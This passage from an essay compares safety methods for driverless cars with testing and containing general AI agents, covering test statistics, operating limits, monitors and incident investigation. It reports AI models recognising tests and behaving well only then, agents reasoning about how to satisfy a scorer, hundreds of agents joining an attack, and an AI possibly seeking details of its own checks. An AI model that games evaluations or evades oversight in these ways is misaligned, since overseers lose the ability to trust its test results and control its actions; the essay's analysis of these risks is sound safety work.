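The search also depended on recognising an incident correctly. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set that included the fourth incident. Cameras on school buses gave regulators an independent count of Waymo's violations, but there may be no similar independent record of an agent's mistakes.

Dalrymple and colleagues use driving as an example of what testing can show, suggesting that after a million safe miles, a car probably fails less than once per million miles. Even under ideal conditions this conclusion is weak, because by the 3/n formula a million safe miles rule out only failure rates above three per million. They add that the conclusion fails if conditions change, for example if other drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars.

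### A system that may recognise a test

Driving software may perform worse on an unfamiliar road, but it doesn't recognize that it is being tested and drive more carefully as a result. Babcock and colleagues expected that an AGI that knew it was being tested would probably try to pass, even if it lacked the property being tested for. METR's findings partly support this. Agents in the OpenAI incident reasoned at length about how a scorer would judge them, and much of what they did was an attempt to satisfy the scorer.

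This undermines the formula used earlier for test results. Suppose a model completes 3,000 tests without a harmful action. If the tests resemble real use, its rate of harmful actions is below one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. But if it recognises 90% of them as tests and behaves well in those for that reason, only the other 300 are informative, and the limit rises to one in 100. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no limit.

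The effect can also go the other way. Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions in the reconstructed incident only after correctly stating that it was a simulation. A test score can't show whether they would be more careful on the real internet or would mistake it for a simulation, as earlier models apparently did.

Car makers can tune a car to pass a known test, so authorities vary the test conditions. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) similarly suggests keeping an AI from learning the details of the checks on it. This is harder than keeping test conditions from a car maker, because the AI may itself search for those details.

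### Should AI developers borrow from vehicles?

Khlaaf makes the clearest case for applying these methods to general AI. AI developers often equate safety with a system doing what its makers intend, whereas safety engineers also ask what harm it could do while working as intended. A car might change lanes as planned and still force another driver to brake hard, so it needs a separate rule about its effect on others. An ODD makes the assessment manageable by specifying where and for whom the system is meant to work.

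Dalrymple and colleagues use the history of bridge engineering to argue that AI in safety-critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The evaluation group METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That would make the handling of AI incidents more like the NTSB's handling of crashes.

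Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the 2016 containment paper, concludes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that powerful AI systems can't be contained. Part of his evidence is a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. If he is right, methods that work for cars could give false confidence about a highly capable AI.

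The proof is narrower than that conclusion, because a monitor doesn't have to judge every program correctly if it may block whatever it can't show to be safe. Car monitors already work this way, and they cause some needless braking. The disruption could be much greater for a general agent, because a strict monitor might block most of its useful work. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) says that it may be infeasible to keep a highly intelligent AI in a box, but that boxing may still help with more limited systems.

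Khlaaf also acknowledges that methods for predicting random hardware failures, such as worn-out parts, don't suit software, whose failures come from its design. She adds that many of the ways engineers build confidence in ordinary software don't yet work on learned models. But driverless cars have this problem too, which is a reason to borrow the methods developed for learned driving software rather than those for brakes.

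Checking that a boundary holds, keeping records out of a system's control and investigating incidents independently are easier to transfer to general AI systems, because these methods don't depend on the system having only a few possible actions. Crash statistics and proofs about following distance rely on driving being a narrow task, so they are much harder to transfer.

Operating limits sometimes failed even for cars. Waymo's weather restrictions came too late for a car in Atlanta, and three of its cars entered a closed freeway lane days after the company tightened its limits. *Assured autonomy* (2025) argues from the school bus recall that AI in operation generally needs monitoring, hard constraints and tests against rare events. Waymo had all of these in some form, so having them is not enough to prevent such failures.

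Waymo could at least restrict its whole fleet within days, and no one was hurt when its cars entered the closed lanes. An agent's failure may spread faster. In the OpenAI incident, hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours of one agent finding a way in. Developers who adopt limits from driverless cars should also plan for those limits to fail, for example by running fewer agents at once and giving each one access that expires.
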